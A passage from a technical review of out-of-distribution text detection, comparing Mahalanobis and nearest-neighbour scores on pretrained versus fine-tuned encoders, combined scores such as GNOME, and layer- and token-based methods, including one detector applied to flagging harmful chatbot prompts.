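Uppaal and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, and took the first-position vector as each text's features. They tested nine pairs of ID and OOD data. In seven, the ID data were 20 Newsgroups posts and the OOD texts came from other datasets, including Multi30K (image captions) and two sets of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, MNLI and RTE. The eighth pair was a background shift, with IMDB reviews as ID and SST-2 snippets as OOD. The ninth split the News Category dataset by topic.

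For comparison, they fine-tuned the same encoder for ten passes through the ID data with each of three objectives. The first was ordinary cross-entropy. The second was also cross-entropy, but after three passes of masked-word training on the ID texts. The third combined cross-entropy with a contrastive loss, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes other texts away.

The table gives the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance, in per cent, for the eight pairs that involve two datasets.

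| ID data | OOD data | Unchanged model | Cross-entropy | Best of the three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI | 0.0 | 16.6 | 15.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0.0 | 28.5 | 24.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 1.2 | 20.6 | 15.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K | 0.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | News Category | 0.0 | 23.4 | 21.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
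| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4 | 61.8 | 61.8 |

The unchanged model performs best in every row. The difference looks smaller in AUROC. On RTE, the best fine-tuned model scores 95.2% and the unchanged model 100%, yet the fine-tuned model accepts a quarter of the OOD texts. Uppaal and colleagues also tested a contrastive method from 2021 by Wenxuan Zhou, Fangyu Liu and Muhao Chen. It nearly matched the unchanged model on SST-2, Multi30K and CLINC150, with an FPR95 of 1.5% or less, but accepted 38.3% of the News Category items.

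The gap is widest for film reviews. Both datasets have the same two classes, so training a model to separate positive from negative reviews does little to preserve information about where a review came from. When the score is nearest-neighbour distance, the unchanged model accepts 21.0% of the SST-2 snippets instead of 0.4%, but the model fine-tuned with cross-entropy is still much worse at 74.1%.

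This test also contained far more IMDB reviews than SST-2 snippets, an imbalance that does not affect AUROC or FPR95. It does affect the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged texts that are OOD as the threshold loosens. With Mahalanobis distance, this area was 86% for the unchanged model and 23% after cross-entropy fine-tuning.

Most of these results come from a single training run, but three runs on two of the pairs gave nearly the same figures. A more serious concern is that text length may account for part of the near-perfect scores. IMDB is the only OOD dataset that the unchanged model does not separate perfectly from 20 Newsgroups, and its reviews are nearly as long as the newsgroup posts. SST-2 snippets, CLINC150 requests and News Category items are far shorter.

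An unchanged encoder is a poor classifier. When Uppaal and colleagues trained only a classification head for 20 Newsgroups, accuracy was about 61% after 100 passes through the data, while full fine-tuning reached 86% after 10. An engineer would probably keep two encoders, a fine-tuned one to predict labels and the original to detect out-of-distribution text, and run every text through both.

### Domain clusters before and after fine-tuning

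Uppaal and colleagues explain their results by the way pretraining arranges texts. In two-dimensional plots of RoBERTa's original features, the newsgroup posts, RTE and SST-2 each form a separate cluster. Any text from another dataset is therefore far from all the ID examples.

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, had already found such clusters. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They averaged each sentence's last-layer token vectors and fitted a mixture of five Gaussian distributions to these averages, without using the source labels. They then named each cluster after its most common source and counted the sentences that came from that source.

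The share of sentences that matched was 87.7% with BERT-base, 79.1% with RoBERTa-base, and 53.7% with averaged word2vec vectors. The paper lists 15.1% for random assignment, which must be an error, because the share cannot fall below 20% with five equally large sources.

The clusters follow a sentence's subject and style more than the file it came from. A subtitle mentioning the International Criminal Court in The Hague was placed in the legal cluster, and more than half of the sentences wrongly placed with the software manuals contained numbers. Short texts are also harder to place. Misplaced sentences averaged 11.6 tokens, compared with 20.5 for the whole collection.

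RoBERTa's match rate of 79% is well below near-perfect detection, but the tasks differ. Aharoni and Goldberg's program had to discover the groups from single sentences, while a detector starts with ID examples and, for 20 Newsgroups, works with much longer texts. Their experiment makes the explanation plausible but does not show that domain clusters alone can produce an FPR95 of zero.

Fine-tuning breaks up the single ID cluster. To classify newsgroup posts, the encoder has to separate posts about motorcycles from posts about space, and it applies the same learned changes to texts it was not trained on. According to Uppaal and colleagues, these changes move an OOD text part of the way towards the classes it most resembles, so it ends up between them. It is then much nearer to the ID data than it was before fine-tuning.

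An experiment with nearest-neighbour distance fits this account. On 20 Newsgroups and RTE, detection with the fine-tuned encoders stayed good as *k* increased, until *k* reached the number of examples in a class, about 400 to 600. Beyond that, an ID post's *k*-th neighbour belongs to another class, so the distance to it no longer differs much from the distance for an OOD text. The unchanged model's performance did not drop at larger values of *k*, as expected if its ID data form a single cluster.

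### Unseen classes from the same source

The same explanation predicts that the unchanged model will fail when ID and OOD texts share a domain, and it does fail on the ninth pair. Uppaal and colleagues built this pair by dividing the topics of News Category into two groups, keeping near-duplicates such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" together. One group supplied the ID data, and the other, which included sports, travel and science, supplied the OOD data.

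The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95, in per cent. The fine-tuned row is for the contrastive objective.

| Model | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.0 / 93.9 | 81.6 / 84.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.7 / 46.7 | 92.5 / 46.5 |

With Mahalanobis distance, the unchanged model is barely better than chance at detecting OOD items. Plots of its features show the two groups of topics overlapping, and fine-tuning separates them. Even so, the fine-tuned model classifies almost half of the OOD items as in-distribution.

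The paper's main results probably contain a copying error. They list the same eight figures for cross-entropy as for the contrastive objective on this pair, and the published version repeats them. An appendix that follows each objective through training gives different final values for cross-entropy, with an AUROC of 88.7% using Mahalanobis distance and 92.4% using nearest neighbours. The contrastive values there match the main results, so the cross-entropy row is probably wrong. The correction is too small to affect the comparison with the unchanged model.

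The gap between the unchanged model's two scores matters more, because an AUROC of 81.6% with nearest neighbours means that the pretrained features hold information about a news item's topic that Mahalanobis distance largely fails to use. Ren and colleagues had likewise found that relative Mahalanobis distance recovered much of what ordinary Mahalanobis distance missed in BERT's pretrained features.

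Using the first-position vector may also have put the unchanged model at a disadvantage, since Chen and colleagues found this vector weak at detecting unseen classes. Uppaal and colleagues found almost no difference between the first-position vector and an average of the token vectors, but they compared them only with 20 Newsgroups as ID and other datasets as OOD. Both versions scored close to perfectly on that test, so it could not have shown much difference. The News Category result is therefore good evidence against this detector but weaker evidence against pretrained features in general.

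### An earlier detector that used no labels

*Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) reported results for Mahalanobis distance on BERT and RoBERTa with no further training. Uppaal and colleagues later wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to apply distance-based detection directly to a pretrained language model. They cite the 2021 paper but overlooked these results, listing it among work that fine-tunes on ID data, although only some of its experiments do so.

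The 2021 method was for cases without class labels, such as a system that summarises documents. It uses every layer of the encoder, because nobody knows in advance which layer will reveal an unfamiliar text. Write *z*<sub>ℓ</sub> for the text's vector at layer ℓ, and μ<sub>ℓ</sub> and Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> for the mean and covariance of all the ID vectors at that layer. The method computes one distance per layer and adds them with weights *w*<sub>ℓ</sub>:

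$$M_\ell(x)=(z_\ell-\mu_\ell)^\top\Sigma_\ell^{-1}(z_\ell-\mu_\ell),\qquad S(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}w_\ell\,M_\ell(x).$$

Each distance ignores classes, so it is the marginal distance from the previous section. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around examples of a single kind, sets the twelve weights using the ID texts. The optimisation problem printed in the paper can be solved trivially by setting every weight to zero, so the released code is worth consulting when rebuilding the method.

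The table shows AUROC in per cent for two tests. In the first, SST-2 snippets were in-distribution and the out-of-distribution texts came from four other datasets. In the second, the in-distribution and out-of-distribution requests both came from CLINC150, and the detector was given no intent labels.

| Features | SST-2 against other datasets | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | 78.0 | 58.5 |
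| RoBERTa, best single layer | 89.8 | 59.9 |
| RoBERTa, Euclidean distance at every layer | 99.5 | 56.9 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance at every layer | 99.8 | 78.6 |
| The same, after masked-word training on ID texts | 99.9 | 80.1 |
| The same, after also learning to tell ID texts from books and Wikipedia | 99.9 | 84.4 |

These results already show the pattern that Uppaal and colleagues reported in 2023, with near-perfect detection of other datasets and much weaker detection of unseen requests from the same source. The scaling in Mahalanobis distance hardly matters for detecting other datasets, but it raises AUROC by more than 20 points for the unseen requests.

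Podolskiy and colleagues reached 98.4% on CLINC150 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and none of the versions without labels comes close. Every detector that Xu and colleagues examined failed to flag the request "what oil is best for chicken". It fits none of the 150 intents, but the in-distribution data contain many questions about cooking chicken.

Other groups had also measured distances in untuned encoders. Ren and colleagues measured them in BERT in 2021, and Chen and colleagues published their RoBERTa results in May 2023, two months before Uppaal and colleagues presented theirs at the ACL conference. Uppaal and colleagues added a direct comparison of the unchanged model with several kinds of fine-tuning on the same pairs of datasets.

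### Flagging atypical prompts to language models

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbot safety, treating safe prompts as ID data and harmful prompts as OOD inputs. Its detector learns only from safe prompts, so it needs no catalogue of known attacks. The paper cites the finding that fine-tuning breaks up domain clusters as a reason to leave the embedding models unchanged.

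The detector uses three sentence-embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2. Their developers had already trained them to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors, so they are not raw encoders like RoBERTa. "Unchanged" here means that they were not trained on the safety task.

For each embedding model, the detector draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest safe neighbour. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball and how many balls contain it. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test, and records whether any safe reference prompts fall inside and what share of them do. With three embedding models, this gives twelve numbers per prompt. A one-class support vector machine or a mixture of Gaussians, fitted to the numbers for safe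 prompts, converts the new prompt's numbers into a score.

Ganguly and colleagues describe their main error measure as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. Their figures instead fit the usual FPR95, the share of harmful prompts accepted when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. In one test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the reported rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. In another, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, the rate is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. The results therefore measure how many harmful prompts the detector accepts, and do not directly support the paper's claims about fewer false alarms.

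The table gives AUROC and FPR95, in per cent, for the support vector version, for Google's Perspective API (a toxicity-scoring service), and for ordinary distances computed on the Qwen embeddings. The first three benchmarks contain toxic or hateful text, and the last three contain harmful requests.

| Benchmark | Ganguly and colleagues | Perspective API | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
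| OffensEval | 99.4 / 2.0 | 92.1 / 51.7 | 72.6 / 96.5 | 80.3 / 90.0 |
| Davidson | 99.1 / 3.5 | 97.9 / 10.7 | 62.9 / 97.6 | 77.2 / 94.3 |
| Civil Comments | 96.8 / 17.2 | 97.1 / 14.1 | 62.3 / 97.7 | 80.0 / 87.9 |
| AdvBench | 95.8 / 17.3 | 79.0 / 95.6 | 27.2 / 99.8 | 42.5 / 100 |
| BeaverTails | 60.8 / 87.6 | 79.2 / 84.3 | 25.2 / 99.7 | 22.1 / 99.7 |
| XSTest | 58.0 / 87.6 | 79.3 / 73.8 | 22.9 / 100 | 45.0 / 100 |

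The new detector does very well on OffensEval and Davidson and poorly on BeaverTails and XSTest. The paper overstates the detector's lead in places. It gives the best competing FPR95 as 75.2% on OffensEval and 61.7% on Davidson, but its results include lower figures for Perspective.

The plain distances do far worse than they did for Uppaal and colleagues, and on AdvBench they rank most harmful requests as more typical than the safe ones. A likely reason is that the ID data here are safe prompts to a chatbot, which cover almost every subject and so do not form one compact cluster with harmful requests outside it.

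The strongest results may also depend on the harmful and safe texts coming from different sources. The harmful texts came from each benchmark, while the safe ones always came from collections of chatbot instructions. OffensEval consists of social-media posts, so a detector could score well by recognising the style of such posts, whether or not they were offensive. Similarly, a detector could reach the reported AUROC of 99.5% for harmful requests about code by recognising that they were about code, because the safe prompts in that comparison were general prompts rather than harmless requests about code.

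The method performs worse when safe and harmful texts come from the same source. On OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse, the support vector version had an AUROC of 93.4% and an FPR95 of 25.2%. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, had a worse AUROC (89.1%) but a better FPR95 (14.8%). On Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, which contains pairs of chatbot responses with the one people preferred marked, every method performed close to chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to toxic language in many of the preferred responses, and conclude that the method depends on well-chosen safe examples.

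Two of the four measurements depend on which other prompts are being tested at the same time. When the researchers removed those two, FPR95 rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%. They also built the detector into vLLM, a program for running language models, where checking the output every 20 tokens increased running time by between 1.5% and 6%. That experiment measured only speed, not how accurate the detector would be on the changing mix of prompts that a live service receives.

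## The case for scoring with both pretrained and fine-tuned features

Most of the evidence for fine-tuning comes from tests on requests with unseen intents, while most of the evidence for leaving the encoder unchanged comes from tests on texts from other datasets. In May 2023, Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same encoder. Fine-tuned features did better on unseen intents but badly on texts from other datasets, and pretrained features showed the reverse. Since nobody knows in advance which kind of unfamiliar text will arrive, they proposed scoring every text with both pretrained and fine-tuned features.

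### Eight tests that separate the two kinds of shift

Chen and colleagues built four tests in which mainly the background changes and four semantic tests in which mainly the classes change. The background tests use two pairs of datasets, and each dataset in a pair serves once as the in-distribution data and once as the out-of-distribution data. One pair is SST-2 and IMDB. The other, from toxicity detection, is a set of tweets averaging 17 tokens and a set of Wikipedia comments called Jigsaw, averaging 68. The semantic tests use News Category, ROSTD and CLINC150, and add AG News, another news dataset, with some topics held out.

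They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on each ID dataset for up to five passes and kept the version that did best on validation data. They then computed Mahalanobis distance on the first-position vector, once with the original encoder and once with the fine-tuned one. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over five random seeds.

| ID data | OOD data | Pretrained features | Fine-tuned features |
|---|---|---|---|
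| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.0 | 91.3 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5 | 47.8 |
| Tweets | Jigsaw | 44.4 | 88.5 |
| Jigsaw | Tweets | 73.7 | 96.3 |
| **Background shift, average** | | **29.9** | **81.0** |
| News Category | Held-out topics | 90.1 | 58.2 |
| AG News | Held-out topics | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| ROSTD | Other requests | 31.3 | 1.1 |
| CLINC150 | Other requests | 73.3 | 12.3 |
| **Semantic shift, average** | | **70.7** | **33.9** |

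Pretrained features do better on all four background tests, and fine-tuned features do better on all four semantic tests, so the pattern does not depend on one unusual dataset. Nearest-neighbour distance gives almost the same averages: 28.7% and 63.9% with pretrained features, and 81.0% and 32.8% with fine-tuned ones.

However, the results behind these averages vary widely between tests. Detectors that use fine-tuned features recognize unfamiliar requests to an assistant very well but accept more than half of the news items on unseen topics as in-distribution. Detectors that use pretrained features separate the two sets of film reviews almost perfectly but do much worse on tweets and Wikipedia comments.

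Scores based on the classifier's output did worse than either distance on background shifts. MSP had an average FPR95 of 88.9% on these shifts, while random scoring would accept 95% of the OOD texts. Its average on semantic shifts was 56.9%. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small generative model, on the ID texts and flagged texts as OOD when the model gave them a low probability. This detector did better than MSP on background shifts (65.8%) but was barely better than random on semantic shifts (93.4%).

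Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning discards general information about a text, such as its length, that the detector needs to detect background shifts. Fine-tuning methods designed to preserve more of this information recovered only part of what was lost, so they took it from the original pretrained encoder.

### Combining the two distances

Their combined score is called GNOME, short for "general textual OOD measurement score". A text first goes through both encoders, which gives a Mahalanobis distance *M*<sub>pre</sub> in the pretrained feature space and another, *M*<sub>ft</sub>, in the fine-tuned one. The detector then standardises each distance. It subtracts the mean distance of ID validation texts in that space and divides by their standard deviation. Finally, it averages the two results:

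$$S_{\text{GNOME}}(x)=\frac12\left(\frac{M_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}}+\frac{M_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right).$$

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation for each space, and they can be estimated without OOD examples. The two distances get equal weight because choosing better weights would require knowing what kind of OOD text to expect.

An invented example shows why the standardising step matters. Suppose a classifier that sorts short news items into business and politics receives three new texts. For ID validation texts, the distances in the pretrained and fine-tuned spaces both average 750, but the standard deviation is 50 in the pretrained space and 300 in the fine-tuned one.

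| Text | Pretrained distance | Fine-tuned distance | Plain average | Standardised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business item | 780 | 1,050 | 915 | (0.6 + 1.0)/2 = 0.8 |
| Long blog post about business | 1,000 | 750 | 875 | (5.0 + 0.0)/2 = 2.5 |
| Short item about sport | 750 | 1,950 | 1,350 | (0.0 + 4.0)/2 = 2.0 |

The blog post is five standard deviations from normal in the pretrained space, strong evidence that it is unfamiliar. In the plain average, that deviation adds only 125 points, less than the ordinary item gains from a single standard deviation in the fine-tuned space. The plain average therefore ranks the blog post as more familiar than the ordinary item. Standardising the scores puts both OOD texts well above the ordinary item.

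Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance. When they did not standardise the distances, average FPR95 rose from 36.9% to 44.0% on background shifts and fell from 36.1% to 33.3% on semantic shifts, as we would expect if the fine-tuned distance dominated the averaged score.

They attribute the imbalance to the different lengths that feature vectors can have in the two spaces, but length cannot fully explain it. If every vector in a space becomes ten times as long, the covariance becomes a hundred times as large, and the Mahalanobis distance stays the same. The distances can still be more spread out in one space than in the other, for example if a few ID texts lie far from every class mean after fine-tuning.

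On both kinds of shift, taking the larger of the two standardised distances was slightly worse than averaging them. Joining or averaging the feature vectors and then computing one distance raised FPR95 on semantic shifts by about 20 points.

### What the combination gains and costs

Across all eight tests, GNOME averages an FPR95 of 36.5%, compared with 50.3% for pretrained features alone and 57.4% for fine-tuned features alone. The best earlier method in the comparison, a contrastive form of fine-tuning, averaged 44.6%.

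GNOME does slightly worse than the better set of features on each kind of shift. When a text is unusual in only one space, GNOME halves its deviation, and the other distance adds noise. A detector that used pretrained features for every background test and fine-tuned features for every semantic test would average about 32%. GNOME comes within five points of that without using information about which kind of shift is present.

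A combined score suits cross-task tests because the class and the source change together. Chen and colleagues used SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups as ID data, with OOD texts that included questions, image captions, translated sentences and sentence pairs for testing logical inference. GNOME's average FPR95 was 13.0%, compared with 17.9% for pretrained features and 32.3% for fine-tuned ones. All of its advantage over pretrained features came from SST-2, where FPR95 fell from 35.8% to 26.0%. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data, the detector using pretrained features already accepted almost no OOD texts, which left GNOME almost no room to improve.

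The worst result is on Jigsaw, where GNOME accepts 85.9% of OOD tweets when Wikipedia comments are the ID data. Averaging makes the result worse, since a detector using only pretrained features accepts 73.7%, but no method in the comparison does well. The reverse test is easier, with an FPR95 of 53.4%. One possible reason is that Wikipedia comments vary more than tweets. A short, informal comment may look much like a tweet, so a detector that accepts 95% of the comments must also accept many tweets.

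GNOME runs every text through two encoders, so Chen and colleagues compared it with other ways of using extra computation. The most obvious is an ensemble, which adds up the scores of several models trained from different random seeds. An ensemble of five fine-tuned models with Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 55.4%, only two points better than one model. It helped on semantic shifts, where its FPR95 of 30.1% was better than GNOME's 36.1%. On background shifts it made almost no difference (80.6% compared with 81.0% for one model), presumably because fine-tuning had removed the same information from all five models.

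GNOME adds only a second distance calculation to a system that already runs both encoders, such as Uppaal and colleagues'. But it roughly doubles the computation and the memory for model weights in a system that uses only one fine-tuned model.

The trade-off also appeared in BERT-base and in RoBERTa-large, which has about three times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base. Each cell gives average FPR95 on background shifts, then on semantic shifts.

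| Encoder | Pretrained features | Fine-tuned features | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.6 / 75.0 | 85.1 / 33.1 | 65.4 / 36.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 29.9 / 70.7 | 81.0 / 33.9 | 36.9 / 36.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 58.7 / 83.6 | 83.3 / 34.6 | 54.1 / 35.8 |

The three encoders perform almost identically after fine-tuning but very differently before it. RoBERTa-large accepts about twice as many background-shifted texts as the smaller RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily better at detection, though part of the gap could come from using the first-position vector. Either way, the pretrained features limit how good a combined score can be. With BERT-base, GNOME still accepts nearly two thirds of background-shifted texts.

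GNOME's lead over pretrained features also depends on the choice of vector. When Chen and colleagues averaged the token vectors from RoBERTa-base's first and last layers, the pretrained features alone had an average FPR95 of 41.8% and GNOME had 35.9%, which reduced the lead from about 14 points to about 6.

Later work on large generative models also uses both the pretrained and fine-tuned models, but compares the probabilities they assign to a text instead of adding distances.

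### Measuring how smoothly a text passes between layers

A second encoder would be unnecessary if the fine-tuned model still held the missing information outside its final vector. Fine-tuning changes an encoder's upper layers more than its lower ones, and the single vector that represents a text omits most of the token-level detail. Several newer methods therefore use more than the final vector from a single model.

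Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, introduced a method called BLOOD. It measures how sharply a small change in a text's vector at one layer would change the vector at the next. Write *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> for the vector at layer ℓ. The Jacobian *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the matrix of all the rates of change between the two layers, and the score is the sum of its squared entries:

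$$\phi_\ell(x)=\lVert J_\ell\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial (h_{\ell+1})_i}{\partial (h_\ell)_j}\right)^2.$$

With vectors of 768 numbers, the matrix *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> has about 590,000 entries, too many to compute for every text and layer. BLOOD therefore estimates the sum of its squared entries by drawing random vectors *v* and *w*, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and averaging (*w*<sup>⊤</sup>*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*v*)<sup>2</sup> over many draws. The cross terms average toward zero, which leaves the sum of the squared entries.

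For instance, suppose a matrix has 1 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its squared entries sum to 1² + 2² = 5. If every entry of the random vectors *w* and *v* is +1 or −1, then *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*Jv* equals 3, 1, −1 or −3 with equal probability. The squares are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. Jelenić and colleagues used 50 pairs of random vectors per layer, drawn from a normal distribution.

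BLOOD was expected to give OOD texts higher scores, on the reasoning that fine-tuning smooths the transformations around ID texts and leaves the rest of the space largely unchanged. In most of the BLOOD experiments, ID vectors did move further during fine-tuning than OOD vectors. Because BLOOD depends on the effects of fine-tuning, it is suited to a fine-tuned model. It also needs no training data once the model has been trained, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs the ID texts, which the publisher of a downloaded model may not have released.

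The tests used RoBERTa and ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to spot replaced words. Eight text classification datasets served as ID data, and the OOD texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied collection of sentences. This table shows the AUROC, in per cent, averaged over the eight datasets. BLOOD here uses only the last transition between layers, which usually worked better than averaging over all transitions.

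| Score | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.5 | 80.3 |
| Energy | 83.4 | 82.0 |
| BLOOD | 80.6 | 87.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.5 | 90.0 |

BLOOD is clearly better than the two output-based scores with ELECTRA, but energy does better on average with RoBERTa. Mahalanobis distance beats BLOOD in 15 of the 16 encoder-dataset combinations. BLOOD is therefore mainly useful when the training data are unavailable.

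BLOOD also works better on harder tasks. When Jelenić and colleagues reduced BigPatent, a set of patent documents, to two classes and fine-tuned RoBERTa again, BLOOD's AUROC fell from 89.5% to 79.7%, while that of MSP rose from 70.2% to 89.7%. They think that harder tasks change the model more, which also makes its transformations of OOD texts less smooth and so easier to tell apart from those of in-distribution texts.

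Two further tests separated semantic shift from background shift. For semantic shift, half of the 20 Newsgroups subjects were ID data and the other half were OOD. BLOOD on RoBERTa had an AUROC of 61.6%, behind MSP at 69.5% and Mahalanobis distance at 72.0%. For background shift, with SST-2 as ID data and Yelp reviews as OOD, BLOOD came first with 62.7%, compared with 54.3% for MSP and 59.4% for Mahalanobis distance. On ELECTRA, the background test gave 59.4% for BLOOD and 39.3% for Mahalanobis distance, which is worse than chance.

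The transitions between layers of a fine-tuned model therefore contain some information about background that its final vector lacks, but an AUROC of about 60% is still poor. For comparison, the pretrained features in Chen and colleagues' experiments separated SST-2 from IMDB with an AUROC of 99.99%, although Yelp reviews may be a harder test.

### Mixing the features from several layers

Instead of measuring the change from one layer to the next, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Mahalanobis*, combine the layers' vectors directly. Their method gives each layer a calculated weight *w*<sub>ℓ</sub>, adds the weighted vectors, and computes one Mahalanobis distance from the result:

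$$z_{\text{mix}}=\sum_{\ell}w_\ell\,z_\ell.$$

Unlike Xu, Ren and colleagues' 2021 detector, which added up one distance per layer, this method needs only one covariance matrix. However, it requires all layers to have vectors of the same length, which is true of BERT and RoBERTa but not of some image models.

The main results for X-Mahalanobis are on images. *MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its published scores for a vision transformer with ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, as ID data. X-Mahalanobis has an average FPR95 of 25.5% over five OOD image sets, compared with 56.5% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the last layer. The comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing layers, because X-Mahalanobis also fine-tunes on the ID images, whereas the ordinary distance was computed from a frozen network.

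Hossain and colleagues' own method leaves the network frozen, so it gives a cleaner estimate. It takes the vectors from the last layer and one selected earlier layer, scales each to length one, joins them end to end, and computes a single distance. Its average FPR95 is 36.0%, compared with 46.9% for the same kind of distance on the last layer only.

Even that gain comes partly from shrinkage, which steadies the estimate of the covariance matrix. In a separate test, which used blurred and otherwise degraded photographs as OOD data, adding the earlier layer to the last one raised AUROC only from 74.9% to 76.1%. Shrinkage then raised it to 84.4%. Joining two layers doubles the length of the vector, so the covariance matrix has four times as many entries to estimate from the same number of examples.

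Choosing the weights is also difficult. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) describes an experiment on three image tasks that fitted the layer weights to one OOD dataset at a time, and the best weights changed with the dataset. Calculating the weights from ID data alone, as X-Mahalanobis does, avoids fitting them to one kind of outlier, but no single set of weights is likely to suit every kind.

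In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave an autonomous AI research system 107 published papers to improve on. These included the paper on X-Mahalanobis, one of these image methods, and the system designed a new OOD detection method called Procrustes-DS. Mixing layers might recover background information from a fine-tuned text classifier, but this has not yet been tested as directly as Chen and colleagues tested their two sets of features.

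### Keeping the information in individual tokens

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) studies text and looks at tokens instead of layers. It starts from the problem that averaging token vectors can hide what is unusual about a text. Suppose every ID text has two tokens, with vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an OOD text has tokens with vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate the OOD text from the ID texts.

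AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. For a learned direction *w* and token vectors *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>S</sub>, the pooled value is

$$p_w(x)=\sum_{s}a_s\,w^\top z_s,\qquad a_s=\frac{e^{\beta w^\top z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta w^\top z_t}}.$$

Tokens that point along *w* get more weight, and the constant β sets how much more. With *w* = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two ID tokens have projections of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled value is about 1.93. Both OOD tokens have projections of 0, so their pooled value is 0. The two texts are now easy to tell apart.

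The full method uses many directions. For each one, it subtracts the pooled value for all the tokens in the ID data from the input's pooled value and squares the difference. It then sums the squares over all directions. If β is zero, every token gets the same weight, and if there are also as many directions as the vectors have dimensions, the sum becomes an ordinary Mahalanobis distance. AP-OOD can therefore be seen as a Mahalanobis distance that also learns how much weight to give each token.

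Training changes only the directions and leaves the language model frozen. It minimizes the distances of ID texts, with a penalty that keeps the directions from shrinking to zero. OOD examples are optional, although adding some improved the results.

In their main test, Hofmann and colleagues used a PEGASUS model fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles. Such models can fail badly on other sources. They describe one that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". The OOD texts were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 other news publications, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.7%. The best competing method, Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map ID texts close to a single point, had 27.8%, and Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens had 39.7%.

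The CNN and Daily Mail articles are the most informative case because they are news, like the ID data, and differ mainly in source. Mahalanobis distance accepted 92.2% of them, while AP-OOD, which used token vectors from the same fine-tuned model, accepted 12.9%. So a detector can miss a change of source even when the fine-tuned model has kept the information needed to detect it.

The gain was much smaller on English-to-French translation. AP-OOD's best average FPR95 was 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for perplexity, a score based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own output. One possible reason is that the inputs are single sentences, so averaging over fewer tokens loses less information.

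These results also don't show that attention pooling would help a fine-tuned text classifier detect out-of-distribution inputs. A summariser has to carry over many details from its input, while a sentiment classifier only has to separate two classes and may keep much less in its token representations. Hofmann and colleagues' closest evidence comes from a classifier that identifies machines by their sound. When some machines were left out of training, FPR95 was 22.4% with AP-OOD, compared with 36.4% with MSP.

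## The case for changing how the model is fine-tuned

Detectors that combine two encoders, several layers or individual tokens still rely on an encoder fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Some researchers prefer to change the fine-tuning itself. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it does not directly keep unfamiliar texts away from the known classes. If the objective or the length of training causes poor detection, a better procedure could produce one encoder that both classifies and detects well.

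### Two contrastive losses

*Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) proposed adding a second loss to cross-entropy. With no OOD examples to train on, Zhou, Liu and Chen used texts from the other known classes as substitutes. An encoder that keeps film reviews of one class well away from those of the other might also keep them away from texts that belong to no known class.

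They compared two versions of the loss. Both work on a batch of *M* labelled texts. For text *i*, let *P*(*i*) be the other texts in the batch with the same label, *N*(*i*) the texts with different labels, and *A*(*i*) all the texts except *i*. The supervised contrastive loss, which other researchers had already used to improve classification, is

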